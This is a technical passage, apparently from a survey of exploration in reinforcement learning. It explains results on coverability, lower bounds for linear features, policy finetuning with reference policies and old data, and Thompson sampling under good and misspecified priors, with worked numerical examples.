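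The combination lock with two actions has at most two states at each step, one on the chain and one in the dead end. For each of the four state-action pairs, some policy reaches it with certainty, so the sum is 4. Suppose the learner sees a camera image instead of the state, and each state has billions of possible images, none shared with another state. The probabilities of a state's images add up to the probability of that state, so the sum is still 4. Xie and his co-authors prove that this holds in general, and that background noise unaffected by the learner's actions, such as passing traffic, does not raise coverability either.

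Their main theorem concerns GOLF, an existing optimistic algorithm. GOLF keeps every candidate value function that is consistent with the data, acts on the one that predicts the highest total reward, and updates the set after each episode. With total reward between 0 and 1, it needs about

H² · C_cov · log|F| / ε²

episodes, where F is the class of candidate value functions. It never looks for the covering distribution μ and never learns what it is.

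The proof shows why it is enough for μ to exist. An optimistic policy does badly only where its prediction is wrong, and the prediction can be badly wrong only where there is little past data. For each state-action pair, Xie and colleagues define a burn-in phase that lasts until the total probability of past visits reaches C_cov · μ(s, a). Since μ sums to one, the burn-in phases at a given step account for at most 2 · C_cov of lost reward in total. After burn-in, the past data cover the pair well enough that the error on new episodes is comparable to the error on old ones, which the algorithm keeps small. Low coverability therefore limits how often the predictions can be badly wrong.

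The one-leaf tree fails this test. For each of the A^H final state-action pairs, some policy reaches it with certainty, so a distribution that covers them all must be spread over all A^H pairs, and C_cov is A^H, or 1,048,576 in the running example. The 0.8 policy still finds the correct path once in 87 tries, because it only has to cover one path. In the problem with two answers, coverability is at most 2, because a fair coin covers both answers, but the base policy's coverage can be arbitrarily poor.

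Covering only the best policy is enough for a learner that starts from a base policy, but not here. The distribution that the best policy generates always covers that policy perfectly, so the mere existence of a covering distribution doesn't help the learner. Coverage of a single policy helps only a learner that can sample from the covering distribution. Xie and colleagues also tried a looser condition, in which μ must cover only the prediction errors of the candidate value functions. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset can work under this condition, but a learner that has to explore may need exponentially many episodes.

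Their theorem also assumes Bellman completeness. Each candidate value function for step h + 1 defines a function of the state and action at step h, equal to the immediate reward plus the expected best value that the candidate predicts at the next state. Completeness requires this function to be in the class of candidates for step h. This is stronger than realizability, which requires only that the true optimal value functions be in the class. Adding functions to a class preserves realizability but can break completeness, because the functions defined by the new candidates must also be in the class. Xie and colleagues left open whether coverability and realizability suffice without completeness.

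XPO does not need the assumption because it applies only where transitions are deterministic, as they are when a model appends tokens to a text. This removes the difficulty that a learner faces with random transitions, where it sees one sample of the next state and cannot easily tell an error in its value function from chance in the transition. For general policy classes, XPO needs about C_cov · log|Π|/ε² preference queries, with the same exponential factor in R_max as before. It also requires realizability of the policy class and a bound on how far its policies can stray from the base policy. In a language model's tree of tokens, however, C_cov can be as large as the number of answers unless the policy class is narrow, so XPO's advantage there has to come from the features.

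### Pretrained features as a prior

Pretraining is the obvious source of such features. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether good features are enough when a task has many steps and the features describe single state-action pairs. Their answer is mostly negative. They take the one-leaf tree with two actions and give each state a random unit vector in d dimensions as its features. In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles. If the weights for a step are the feature vector of the state on the correct path, then the predicted value is 1 for that state and within a small error δ of 0 for all the others. The features therefore represent the optimal values well and, by a similar argument, the values of every policy.

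They help the learner hardly at all. Any algorithm that finds a policy within one half of the best with probability 0.9 needs at least about

min{ 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) }

episodes, even if it knows all the transitions and can start from any state. With an error of δ = 0.1, about 111,000 features are enough to make the bound 2^100 for a task with 100 steps.

The reason is that the learner's equations are only approximate. If values were exactly linear, each unrewarded leaf would give the learner an exact equation for the weights, and d independent equations would determine them. With an error of δ, an unrewarded leaf implies only that the predicted value there is between −δ and δ. Because the features are nearly orthogonal, this holds for almost every candidate for the correct path, so the observation rules out almost none of them. Representing every possible tree with one rewarded leaf exactly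 would take one feature per leaf. Allowing an error of δ reduces the number of features to the order of H/δ², but does not similarly reduce the number of trials.

The error a learner can tolerate in its features depends on d, the number of features. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, summarise what was known for learners that can restart from any state and whose features represent the values of all policies with an error of at most δ. Such a learner can get within about √d · δ of the best policy with a polynomial number of queries, but getting within about δ takes exponentially many. If δ = 0.01 and the best possible total reward is 1, the shortfall achievable with polynomially many queries is about 0.03 with 10 features and about 0.63 with 4,000.

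Their own theorem has no approximation error, since they assume that the optimal values are exactly linear in the features. They still prove that any planner needs a number of queries exponential in d or H, whichever gives the smaller number. Their construction has deterministic transitions, exponentially many actions and random rewards only at the last step. There, the right action is better than the others by an exponentially small amount, and this difference grows by a constant factor with each step back towards the start. If the factor were 2 and the task had 20 steps, the difference at the last step would be about one millionth, and detecting it through noise would take about 10^12 samples. At the first step the difference is large, but the learner has too many actions to try. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) extends the exponential bound to problems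 with few actions.

Weisz and his co-authors also give an algorithm that needs about H⁵ · d^(H+1)/ε² queries, which is d²/ε² for a single choice (H = 1). The same features can be an excellent prior or a nearly useless one, depending on what they describe. The lower bound for long tasks does not apply if the features make the reward of a whole answer exactly linear, because the learner then faces one choice among answers. It may apply in full if they only make the values of partial answers linear.

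### What makes good features sufficient

In the construction of Weisz et al., noise in the rewards hides the small differences. When transitions and rewards are deterministic and the optimal values are exactly linear, an earlier algorithm by Wen and Van Roy makes at most d mistakes over any number of episodes.

Another remedy is to assume an action gap, meaning that in every state the best action beats the second best by at least some constant. This rules out exponentially small differences, but *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that a learner restricted to ordinary episodes still needs exponentially many of them. In the paper's construction, every action other than a hidden best one has at least a 50% chance of ending the useful part of the episode, and otherwise moves the learner to a new state.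 The learner gets information about the hidden action only by taking it or by surviving until the last step. With 4,000 features, there are about a million actions to choose from. With 20 steps, the chance of surviving to the last one is at most 1 in 524,288.

A learner with reset access can start from any state, so it can go straight to the last step, where the rewards are linear in the features, and solve for the weights with d + 1 queries. More generally, a learner with resets can work backwards if the problem has an action gap. It first estimates the values at the last step closely enough to identify the best action in every state, which the gap makes possible with a moderate number of samples. It then starts one step earlier and plays the known best actions to the end of the episode, so the total reward is an unbiased sample of the optimal value. Without a gap, a small error in an estimated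 value can lead the learner to choose the wrong action, and such errors can build up over the steps.

A KL penalty can serve the same purpose as the gap. Under the penalty, the optimal policy is a smooth function of the values, so a small error in a value changes the action probabilities slightly instead of switching the policy to another action. Foster and his co-authors prove that any problem whose optimal penalised values are linear in the features is learnable with resets.

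Linear transitions solve the problem without a gap or resets. Suppose the reward is linear in φ(s, a) and the probability of moving to state s′ is ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ for some unknown vectors μ(s′). For any function V of the next state, the expected value of V is ⟨φ(s, a), Σ μ(s′)V(s′)⟩, which is linear in the same features. The features can therefore represent every estimate the learner carries back from one step to the previous one, so Bellman completeness follows automatically. The assumption is strong because the features must capture everything about where an action leads, including details that don't affect the reward.

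The table lists these results. "Few" means polynomial in d and H, and also in 1/gap where a gap is assumed.

| Promise about the features | Ordinary episodes | Resets to any state |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal values exactly linear, no randomness | few | few |
| Optimal values linear up to a small error | exponential | exponential |
| Optimal values exactly linear | exponential | exponential |
| Optimal values exactly linear, with an action gap | exponential | few |
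| Rewards and transitions exactly linear | few | few |
| Best policy exactly linear, with a margin | exponential | exponential |

The last row is another theorem by Du et al., in which a linear rule on the features picks the best action in each state and separates it from the alternative by a clear margin. For a single step this would be an ordinary classification problem. Over H steps, the learner needs at least about min{2^H, 2^d} episodes. If it could watch an expert, it could copy the expert's choices from a polynomial number of demonstrations. The features can represent a good policy in both cases, but without the expert the learner has no efficient way to reach the states whose rewards would identify that policy.

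### Learning with only a class of policies

The weakest form of structure is a set Π of policies, with no features, no value functions and no guarantee that Π contains the best possible policy. The goal, called agnostic learning, is to come within ε of the best policy in Π. Trying each policy in turn takes about |Π|/ε² episodes, which is far too many when Π contains every policy a neural network can represent. In 1999, Kearns, Mansour and Ng showed how to reuse the same experience to evaluate every policy. In the simplest form of their method, the learner acts at random and evaluates each policy on the episodes whose actions happen to agree with it. With A actions and H steps, this takes about A^H · log|Π|/ε² episodes. That number grows only logarithmically with the size of Π, but exponentially with H, because fewer random episodes agree with any given policy as episodes get longer. With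 two actions and 20 steps, about one in 1,048,576 does.

*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) studies which policy classes can be learned with few samples. It measures a class by its spanning capacity, the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step of a deterministic environment. For the class of all policies in the binary tree, this is 2^H. For the class of policies that take the first action everywhere except in at most one state, it is H + 1, or 21 in a 20-step task, even though the class contains a different policy for every state in the tree. With resets, a learner can do well with few samples exactly when the spanning capacity is small, but a small spanning capacity is not always enough with ordinary episodes in a random environment.

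An expert who reports the optimal value of any action may not help either. In one family of problems from the same paper, every action before the last few steps has an optimal value of 1, so the expert's reports on those steps are uninformative. The learner has to find a hidden sequence of actions by trial, or learn the right action separately across the states of the last step, which takes on the order of 2^H queries.

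A pretrained model can supply a narrow class as well as a distribution. In the earlier example, where the base policy's most probable action is wrong at four of the 20 steps, a learner could consider only paths that depart from the most probable action at four steps or fewer. This leaves 6,196 of the more than one million paths in the tree, including the correct one. Sampling from the base policy finds the correct path in about 89 tries, because the probabilities also indicate which departures are likely.

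## The view that a reference policy or old data adds little in the worst case

Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Finetuning*, proved that in the worst case a learner with both a reference policy and a good exploration algorithm cannot beat a learner with only one of them, at least when the number of states is finite. Later researchers have mostly looked for problems easier than that worst case.

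### The policy finetuning bound

The learner faces a Markov decision process with S states, A actions and H steps. Each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, so the total can reach H. The learner knows the action probabilities of a reference policy π_ref. It may play that policy or any other, and every episode counts towards the cost. The quality of the reference is its concentrability,

C* = max over h, s, a of d_h^{π*}(s, a) / d_h^{π_ref}(s, a),

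where π* is a best policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and d_h^π(s, a) is the same visit probability as in coverability. Unlike coverability, C* concerns a distribution that the learner can actually sample. In the running example the ratio grows by a factor of 1.25 at each step and peaks at the last one, so C* equals the coverage coefficient of 87.

One plan is to play the reference for n episodes and then learn offline from the data. Xie et al. do this with a pessimistic algorithm, which subtracts a margin from each action's estimated value and picks the policy with the highest remaining estimate. The margin is larger for actions tried less often. Because the margins offset overestimates, the chosen policy's shortfall is at most about the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. The reference will have tried the best action in state s at step h at least about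 n · d_h^{π*}(s)/C* times, and the margin shrinks with the square root of that count. Adding the margins over all steps and states gives a shortfall of about √(H³SC*/n), so the plan needs about H³SC*/ε² episodes when ε is small. This number does not depend on A because the best policy uses only one action per state.

The other plan ignores the reference and explores from scratch, which takes about H³SA/ε² episodes. The main theorem of Xie and colleagues is that any algorithm, however it combines the two, needs at least a constant times

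H³ · S · min{C*, A} / ε²

episodes on some problem, provided that C* is at least 2 and ε is at most 1/12. The table gives the costs for 50 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, in millions of episodes divided by ε², without constants and logarithms.

| Plan | C* = 3 | C* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline learning from the reference | 1.2 | 16 |
| Exploration from scratch | 4 | 4 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | 1.2 | 4 |

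The learner should play only the reference policy when C* = 3 and ignore it when C* = 40. Since C* is at least 2, the reference policy can reduce the number of samples needed by at most a factor of about A/2, which is five here.

The proof constructs an environment made up of many small guessing problems. Let K be the smaller of C* and A, rounded down. At each of the first H steps, the learner is in one of S states, and with probability 1/H it leaves for either a good state, which later gives a reward of 1 at each of H further steps, or a bad state, which gives no reward. When the learner leaves, it reaches the good state with probability 1/2, or 1/2 + τ if it took the one hidden action for that state and step. The hidden actions are always among the first K actions, and the reference policy chooses uniformly among those K. Its concentrability is therefore at most C*, but the learner can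 infer from it only that the other actions can be ignored.

This leaves HS separate problems with K options each. In n episodes, each option gets about n/(SK) trials on average, but only one trial in H leads out of the state and is informative. Detecting a bias of τ takes about 1/τ² informative trials, so the learner needs about HSK/τ² episodes. With fewer, it gets at least a quarter of the problems wrong on average and loses at least τH/12 in reward. Setting that loss to ε gives τ = 12ε/H, so the learner needs H³SK/ε² episodes, up to a constant factor.

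Comparing C* with A is misleading in the running example. C* is 87 and A is 2, so exploring from scratch looks better, though its guarantee grows with the tree's million or so states. Yet sampling from the reference finds the correct path in 87 tries on average. The discrepancy comes from the factor S. The best policy visits every state in the hard problems but only one state per step in the tree. The sum of margins runs only over states that the best policy visits, so the sample complexity of offline learning in the tree is about H³C*/ε², however many other states there are. The same applies to a language model answering one prompt, so the theorem is weak evidence against pretrained priors there.

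### Data that already exists

The policy finetuning bound charges for every episode of the reference policy. Logs from an old system cost nothing more, so it may be fairer to count only new episodes. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, did this for contextual bandits and still found no worst-case gain from combining the two sources. With n logged choices and m new ones, they prove that every learner's shortfall is, in the worst case, at least about

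min{ (Cd/n)^{1/(2ρ)}, √(d/m) },

where d measures the richness of the class of candidate reward functions. The numbers C and ρ describe how well the logs expose mistakes. If a candidate misjudges the target policy's average reward by g, its mean squared error on the logged choices must be at least g^{2ρ}/C.

For example, take d = 10, C = 5, 50,000 logged choices and 1,000 new ones. With ρ = 1, the shortfall is about 0.03 using only the logs and about 0.1 using only the new choices, so the new choices add almost nothing. With ρ = 2, the shortfall using only the logs rises to 0.18, and the learner does better to ignore them. The learner doesn't need to know C or ρ in advance. Nguyen-Tang and Arora use half of the new choices to train an online policy and the other half to choose, by a standard method, between that policy and one trained on the logs. This comparison adds about 1/√m to the shortfall.

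A more favourable-looking result comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*. They add the old data to the records of an optimistic algorithm before it starts and run it as usual. With N₀ old episodes and N₁ new ones, the shortfall is proportional to

1/√(N₀/C + N₁),

where C is their version of the concentrability of the best policy. Each old episode is thus worth 1/C of a new one, and a matching lower bound shows that the rate is the best possible. The result is compatible with the negative ones because a sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger. If 10,000 old episodes with C = 5 count as 2,000, and the learner adds 2,000 new ones, pooling them reduces the shortfall by a factor of √2 compared with using either alone. It never does better than that. Pooling still has a practical advantage, because the learner does not have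 to decide which source to trust.

Which data help also depends on the goal. For regret, the relevant C in Huang and colleagues' analysis is the largest concentrability over clearly inferior policies. Data from an excellent policy hardly reduce regret, because the learner must still try the alternatives to find out that the policy is excellent. In their simulations with logging policies of varying quality, data from the best policy gave the smallest final shortfall but the largest regret of the three datasets. In a small Markov decision process, the learner with those data even had slightly higher regret than one with no data, because it explored the actions missing from the data.

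### Priors that cover part of the task

The worst case assumes that the reference is equally uninformative everywhere. Xie and his co-authors themselves considered a reference that is good only up to some step h⋆, with concentrability C_p on those steps and no guarantee afterwards. Their algorithm, HOOVI, plays the reference for the first h⋆ steps and uses optimistic exploration to learn the rest. It then goes back and learns the early steps offline, using a cautious estimate of what the later steps are worth. It needs about

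(H² · h⋆ · S · C_p + (H − h⋆)³ · S · A · C_p²) / ε²

episodes. With 100 steps, 100 actions, C_p = 2 and a reference that fails only in the last 10 steps, this is 2.2 million times S/ε², against 100 million times S/ε² for exploration from scratch. Offline learning alone could be hopeless, because even if the reference played uniformly in the last 10 steps, its concentrability could reach 100^10. If the reference fails halfway through and C_p is 4, HOOVI needs about twice as many episodes as exploration from scratch. The guarantee also holds only for very small ε, below about 0.000013 in the favourable case, so it describes the limit of high accuracy.

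Coverage may also be missing in scattered places. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, allow a fraction σ of the best policy's visits to fall outside the well-covered region, and write C*(σ) for the concentrability on the rest. Their algorithm first estimates which states each policy visits. It then collects new episodes with two policies, one that imitates the old data and one that explores what the data lack, and finally learns offline from everything. It does not need to see rewards while it collects data, and it does not need to know σ. For small ε, two conditions are enough:

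- old and new episodes together number at least about H³S · C*(σ)/ε²;
- new episodes number at least about H³SA · min{Hσ, 1}/ε².

In the earlier example with 50 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, suppose the data miss 0.5 percent of the best policy's visits and C*(σ) = 2. The learner then needs 0.4 million/ε² new episodes instead of 4 million/ε², and 0.8 million/ε² old and new episodes in total. Offline learning would fail because the data omit part of what the best policy does.

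The product Hσ is the average number of uncovered steps in one episode of the best policy. The saving disappears when Hσ reaches 1, which in this example happens when only 5 percent of the visits are uncovered. More seriously, the proof requires the number of new episodes to exceed a constant times H^18 · S^14 · A^14, which is about 10^61 here. Li and colleagues thus show that partial coverage helps in principle, but not that it helps at any realistic scale.

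Problems with linear rewards and transitions permit a finer measure. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline-to-online concentrability of a dataset after T new episodes as

min over exploration plans, max over policies π, of ‖φ_π‖² / max{(V* − V^π)², ε²},

computed separately for each step. Here V^π is the value of π, V* is the best value, and φ_π is the average feature vector that π produces at that step. The norm ‖φ_π‖ is the width of that vector, given the old data and T episodes of the exploration plan together. The denominator discounts policies that are obviously bad, since a rough estimate is enough to rule them out. The learner needs about as many new episodes as it takes to push this ratio below 1/(dH⁵) at every step, where d is the number of features. A lower bound has the same form with dH in place of dH⁵.

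They also give a small example in which combining old and new data helps. The first action leads to one of two states, each with three actions. In one state the actions are nearly equal, and telling them apart takes about 1/ε² trials, which the old data already contain. In the other state a few trials of each action are enough, but the old data cover only one action. Old data alone leave a shortfall of order √ε, new data alone take about 1/ε² episodes, and the combination takes about 1/ε^{8/5}. At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the combination takes about 63,000 episodes, compared with a million for new data alone.

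Their measure takes the maximum over all policies, whereas C* involves only the best one. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano trace the difference to whether the learner has to know that it has succeeded. A pessimistic learner given an expert's records may return an excellent policy without being able to verify this. To guarantee that the policy is excellent, the learner needs enough data on every policy that could plausibly be better. Many of the strong results on learning from old data apply to learners that cannot verify their success, while exploration theory usually requires a guarantee.

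Pretraining can also supply an estimate of the long-run value of each action. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, prove that such an estimate does not improve the worst-case rate, even if its error is at most a small fraction ζ of H everywhere. For ε below a constant times ζH, the learner still needs about H³d²/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best policy, the same rate as from scratch. The estimate helps if its errors are easy to spot. Suppose each entry is either exactly right or wrong by at least β, and no policy meets the wrong entries with probability above ρ at any step. The learner then keeps upper and lower bounds on each value and adopts the pretrained estimate once both bounds lie within β/2 of it. This multiplies the number of episodes their baseline needs by about min{ε/β + ρ, 1}, which is 15 percent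 when ε = 0.1, β = 1 and ρ = 0.05. Exact correctness outside a small region is a strong condition, and in a simulated linear problem their method lowered regret by only 15.6 percent.

Old data can reduce computation even when they do not reduce the number of episodes. Optimistic algorithms such as GOLF search over all value functions consistent with the data, which no one knows how to do efficiently in general. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) avoids this search with hybrid Q-learning, which repeatedly fits a value function to old and new data by least squares and acts on it without an exploration bonus. This is safe when the old data cover the states that a good policy visits. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano calculate that hybrid Q-learning needs about d³H⁵ · max{(C*)², 1}/ε² new episodes on linear problems, however much old data it has. Their own method needs about d²H⁶/ε² episodes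 with no old data.

### Starting where a good policy would go

A start-state distribution requires less than a good reference policy, because it only has to cover states and leaves the choice of action to the learner. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this helps. The shortfall of a policy π equals the sum over steps of its average loss, against the best policy's action, in the states that the best policy visits. The learner can't sample those states directly, but it can start episodes from a distribution ν and improve π until no single change of action gains more than δ on average under ν. The shortfall is then at most

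D · H · δ,

where D is the largest ratio between the best policy's probability of being in a state and the probability under ν. Policy gradient theory calls D the distribution mismatch coefficient.

In the 20-step combination lock, a ν that puts equal weight on the chain and the dead end at each step has D = 2, so δ = 0.001 guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.04. In the one-leaf tree, a ν that is uniform over the nodes at each depth has D = 2^19 = 524,288 at the last step, which is too large to guarantee anything at that δ. States saved from runs of the 0.8 policy give D = 1.25^19, about 69, which is still too large. A start distribution therefore adds little if it comes from the same weak policy, while a demonstration of the correct path gives D = 1.

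Restarting requires putting the environment into a chosen state, which is easy for a language model that continues from a saved partial answer but hard for a robot. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) replaces the restart with a guide policy that plays the first part of each episode before the learner takes over. At first the guide plays almost to the end, and the learner takes over progressively earlier as it masters the last steps.

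Suppose the guide picks the right action with probability 0.8 for 19 steps and always gets the last one wrong. Its coverage coefficient is infinite, and sampling from it never succeeds. If the learner takes over for the last step and picks an action at random, it succeeds once in 139 episodes on average. If the guide is also right with probability 0.8 at the last step, rolling in with it and working backwards through all 20 steps with random choices would take about 690 episodes on average, while sampling from the guide alone would take about 87 to find the path.

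### What a wrong prior costs

All of these results assume a prior that is good somewhere. If the base policy in the running example instead gives the right action a probability of only 0.3 at each step, it finds the correct path on average once in 0.3^−20 tries, or about 29 billion, which is roughly 27,000 times as many as uniform play needs.

A simple safeguard is to toss a coin before each episode and play either the prior or the uniform policy throughout. The chance of success is then at least half that of the better policy, so the expected number of episodes until the first success at most doubles. Tossing the coin again at every step would instead average the two policies' action probabilities, and the resulting loss would compound over the episode.

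| Prior's probability of the right action | Prior alone | Coin toss per episode | Coin toss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 87 | 173 | 5,500 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 million | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |
| 0.3 | 29 billion | 2.1 million | 91 million |

If the learner weights the coin so that it plays uniformly in only a tenth of the episodes, it needs 96 tries with the good prior instead of 87, and about 10 million with the bad one.

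The protection this gives depends on the fallback. In the lock with visible states, a systematic learner needs at most 21 episodes, so alternating between it and the prior takes at most 42, however bad the prior is. A language model has 10^94 possible answers of 20 tokens, so uniform play gives it no practical protection, and the fallback would have to be another trained model.

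## The view that a prior is a belief and is worth the information it carries

The lower bounds for reference policies and old data concern the hardest task a learner could meet. A Bayesian learner instead starts from a prior, which is a belief over tasks, and aims to do well on average over it. On this account, pretraining on many tasks supplies the prior, and exploration means finding out which of those tasks the learner now faces. The usual measure of performance is Bayesian regret, the regret over T rounds averaged over tasks drawn from the prior.

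### Posterior sampling

The standard Bayesian method is posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling after the statistician who proposed it in 1933. In each round:

1. The learner draws one task at random from its current belief.
2. It takes the action that would be best if that task were the real one.
3. It observes the outcome.
4. It multiplies the probability of each task by the probability of that outcome under the task, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

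In the earlier example of eight equally likely paths, suppose that rewards are noisy, so that the correct path gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the others 20 percent. If the learner tries one path and gets nothing, the probability that this path is correct falls from 12.5 to 3.4 percent, and the probability for each of the other seven rises to 13.8 percent. The next draw will probably pick a different path. The learner takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far, so it doesn't need the bonus that optimistic algorithms add.

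### Regret, entropy and the information ratio

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, bound the regret of posterior sampling by how uncertain the learner is at the start about the best action a*. They measure this uncertainty by the entropy

Ent(a*) = −Σ P(a* = a) · log P(a* = a),

where the sum is over actions a. Entropy is zero when the learner is certain and log A when all A actions are equally likely. The information gained in a round is the expected fall in entropy. The information ratio is

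Γ = (expected regret in the round)² / (expected information gained in the round),

which *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes as roughly a cost per bit.

The regret in a round is the square root of Γ times the information gained. If Γ never exceeds some number Γ_max, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum over T rounds by the square root of Γ_max · T times the total information gained. That total cannot exceed the starting entropy, because entropy never falls below zero. So

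Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ_max · Ent(a*) · T),

and the average loss per round is at most ε after Γ_max · Ent(a*)/ε² rounds.

To bound Γ, Russo and Van Roy build a matrix with a row and a column for each action. The entry in row a and column b is the amount by which learning that b is best would change the expected reward of a, weighted by the square root of the product of the two actions' probabilities of being best. Posterior sampling's regret in one round is the sum of the diagonal. If rewards vary by at most 1, the information gained is at least twice the sum of all the squared entries, because a large change in an average requires a large change in the distribution behind it. The square of the diagonal sum is at most the rank of the matrix times the sum of squared entries, so Γ is at most half the rank. The rank is at most A in general and at most d when rewards are linear in d features.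 With full feedback, where every trial reveals the outcomes of all actions, Γ is at most 1/2. If an action combines m of d independent components and the learner sees each component's reward, the bound falls from d/2 to d/(2m²), or from 50 to 0.5 when d = 100 and m = 10.

### A confident prior over 1,000 actions

A uniform prior over 1,000 actions has an entropy of 6.9. A prior that puts 90 percent on one action and shares the rest equally among the other 999 has an entropy of 1.02. The table gives the number of rounds after which the bound guarantees an average loss of at most 0.05.

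| Feedback | Bound on Γ | Uniform prior | 90 percent on one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 1,400 | 200 |
| Linear, 10 features | 5 | 13,800 | 2,000 |
| One action at a time, no structure | 500 | 1.38 million | 203,000 |

With the confident prior, the numbers in every row are 6.8 times smaller, while changing the kind of feedback changes them by a factor of 1,000. The bound is loose for the confident prior, because a learner that always chose the favourite would lose at most 0.1 per round on average without learning anything.

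The number of rounds falls much more when the prior rules actions out. Posterior sampling never tries an action that has no chance of being best, so such actions do not count towards A. Narrowing 1,000 actions to eight equally likely ones cuts the entropy from 6.9 to 2.1. When the actions share no structure, it also cuts the bound on Γ from 500 to 4, so the number of rounds falls by a factor of 415. With full feedback, Γ stays at 1/2 and the same prior cuts the number of rounds by a factor of only 3.3.

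### Logarithmic and proportional savings

Averages over the prior hide what happens on a particular task. If the prior gives the truth probability p, a learner with full feedback can keep its regret over T rounds to about √(T · log(1/p)). The number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret is therefore proportional to log(1/p), so raising p from 0.001 to 0.1 cuts it by a factor of three. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) attributes the regret bound to earlier work. Mirror descent, which updates on the rewards of all answers at once, has a similar logarithmic rate.

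When the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took, the dependence on p can be 1/p, and the same improvement in the prior saves a factor of 100. Liu and Li (2015) prove this for two actions and two candidate tasks in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*. In the hard case, the second action has an average reward of 1/2 under both tasks, while the first has an average reward of 1/2 + Δ under the true task and 1/2 − Δ under the other. A learner that believes in the wrong task mostly takes the second action, which gives no evidence about which task is true. It takes the first action in only about a fraction p of rounds and needs about 1/Δ² trials of it, so it takes about 1/(pΔ²) rounds to discover its mistake. The worst-case regret is of order √(T/p) for small p, and about √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. The factor 1/p plays the same role as the coverage coefficient C for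 a single correct answer.

Lattimore shows that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off. With 100 actions and a million rounds, a learner that treats all actions equally has a worst-case regret of about 10,000 whichever action is best. A learner that limits its regret to 1,000 when the action it favours is best must have a regret of about 100,000, up to constants, when some other action is best. With full feedback, where the learner sees every action's reward in each round, putting 90 percent of the prior on the favoured action raises the regret bound for each of the others by only 22 percent compared with a uniform prior.

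A well-calibrated belief does not by itself give good coverage. Suppose exactly one action is rewarded and the learner keeps drawing actions from its prior, ignoring past failures. If the correct action has prior probability p, the learner needs 1/p draws on average. Averaged over the prior, each action contributes p · (1/p) = 1, so the overall average is 1,000 draws for both priors in the table. Posterior sampling, which rules out actions that failed, needs about 500 draws with the uniform prior and 51 with the confident one. With the confident prior, it needs about one draw when the favourite action is correct and about 501 when it is not.

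### How closely entropy measures the value of a prior

Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound on regret that depends on the prior. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) gives one for learners that start with a scientific model's prediction of the best policy. The bound depends on the entropy that remains after the prediction, and posterior sampling matches it up to a factor of √(log K), where K is the number of policies. In the paper's example of dosing the chemotherapy drug 5-FU, the best attainable prior of this kind carries 0.77 units of information, compared with 5.9 for the confident prior over 1,000 actions. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) shows that old data have a similar effect. After a learner sees an expert's past outcomes, the regret bound uses the remaining entropy in place of the starting entropy.

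Entropy can also overstate the difficulty. With 10^94 possible 20-token answers, the entropy of the best one can be as high as 216 nats. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) points out that when actions are related, the learner can act well with only a "blurry" picture of the task, which takes far less information. Even when actions are unrelated, the regret bound need not depend on the entropy of a uniform prior. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, prove that Thompson sampling's regret is at most 14√(AT) for every prior, and that for some prior no algorithm can achieve regret below √(AT)/20.

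A good prior may also reduce regret by only a fixed amount. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) studies linear rewards with a Gaussian prior and noise. In its regret bound, a wider prior adds more regret from initial exploration, but later regret grows as σd√T regardless of the prior, where σ is the size of the noise and d is the number of features. With 10 features, unit noise and a prior whose typical weight vector has length 10, the initial regret is about 100 and the later regret over 10,000 rounds is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A good prior therefore helps most in short tasks.

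### A wrong belief

If the task does not come from the learner's prior, Bayesian regret is no longer a guarantee. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare posterior sampling under a wrong prior with posterior sampling under the right one. The difference in total reward is at most

2 · T² · TV · B,

where TV is the total variation distance between the priors, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, and B is the largest possible gap between two actions' average rewards.

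One factor of T comes from the probability that the two learners choose differently. Averaged over the data, their beliefs differ by at most 2 · TV in any round, so their choices differ at some point in the task with probability at most 2 · T · TV. The other factor comes from the size of the loss, since the learner with the wrong prior may lose up to B in each of the T rounds once its choices differ from those of the learner with the right prior. With TV = 0.001 and B = 1, the loss is at most 0.2 over 10 rounds and 20 over 100. Beyond 500 rounds, the bound exceeds the total reward at stake. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about T² · TV/2 when there are many more actions than rounds and TV is far below 1/T, so quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case for short tasks.

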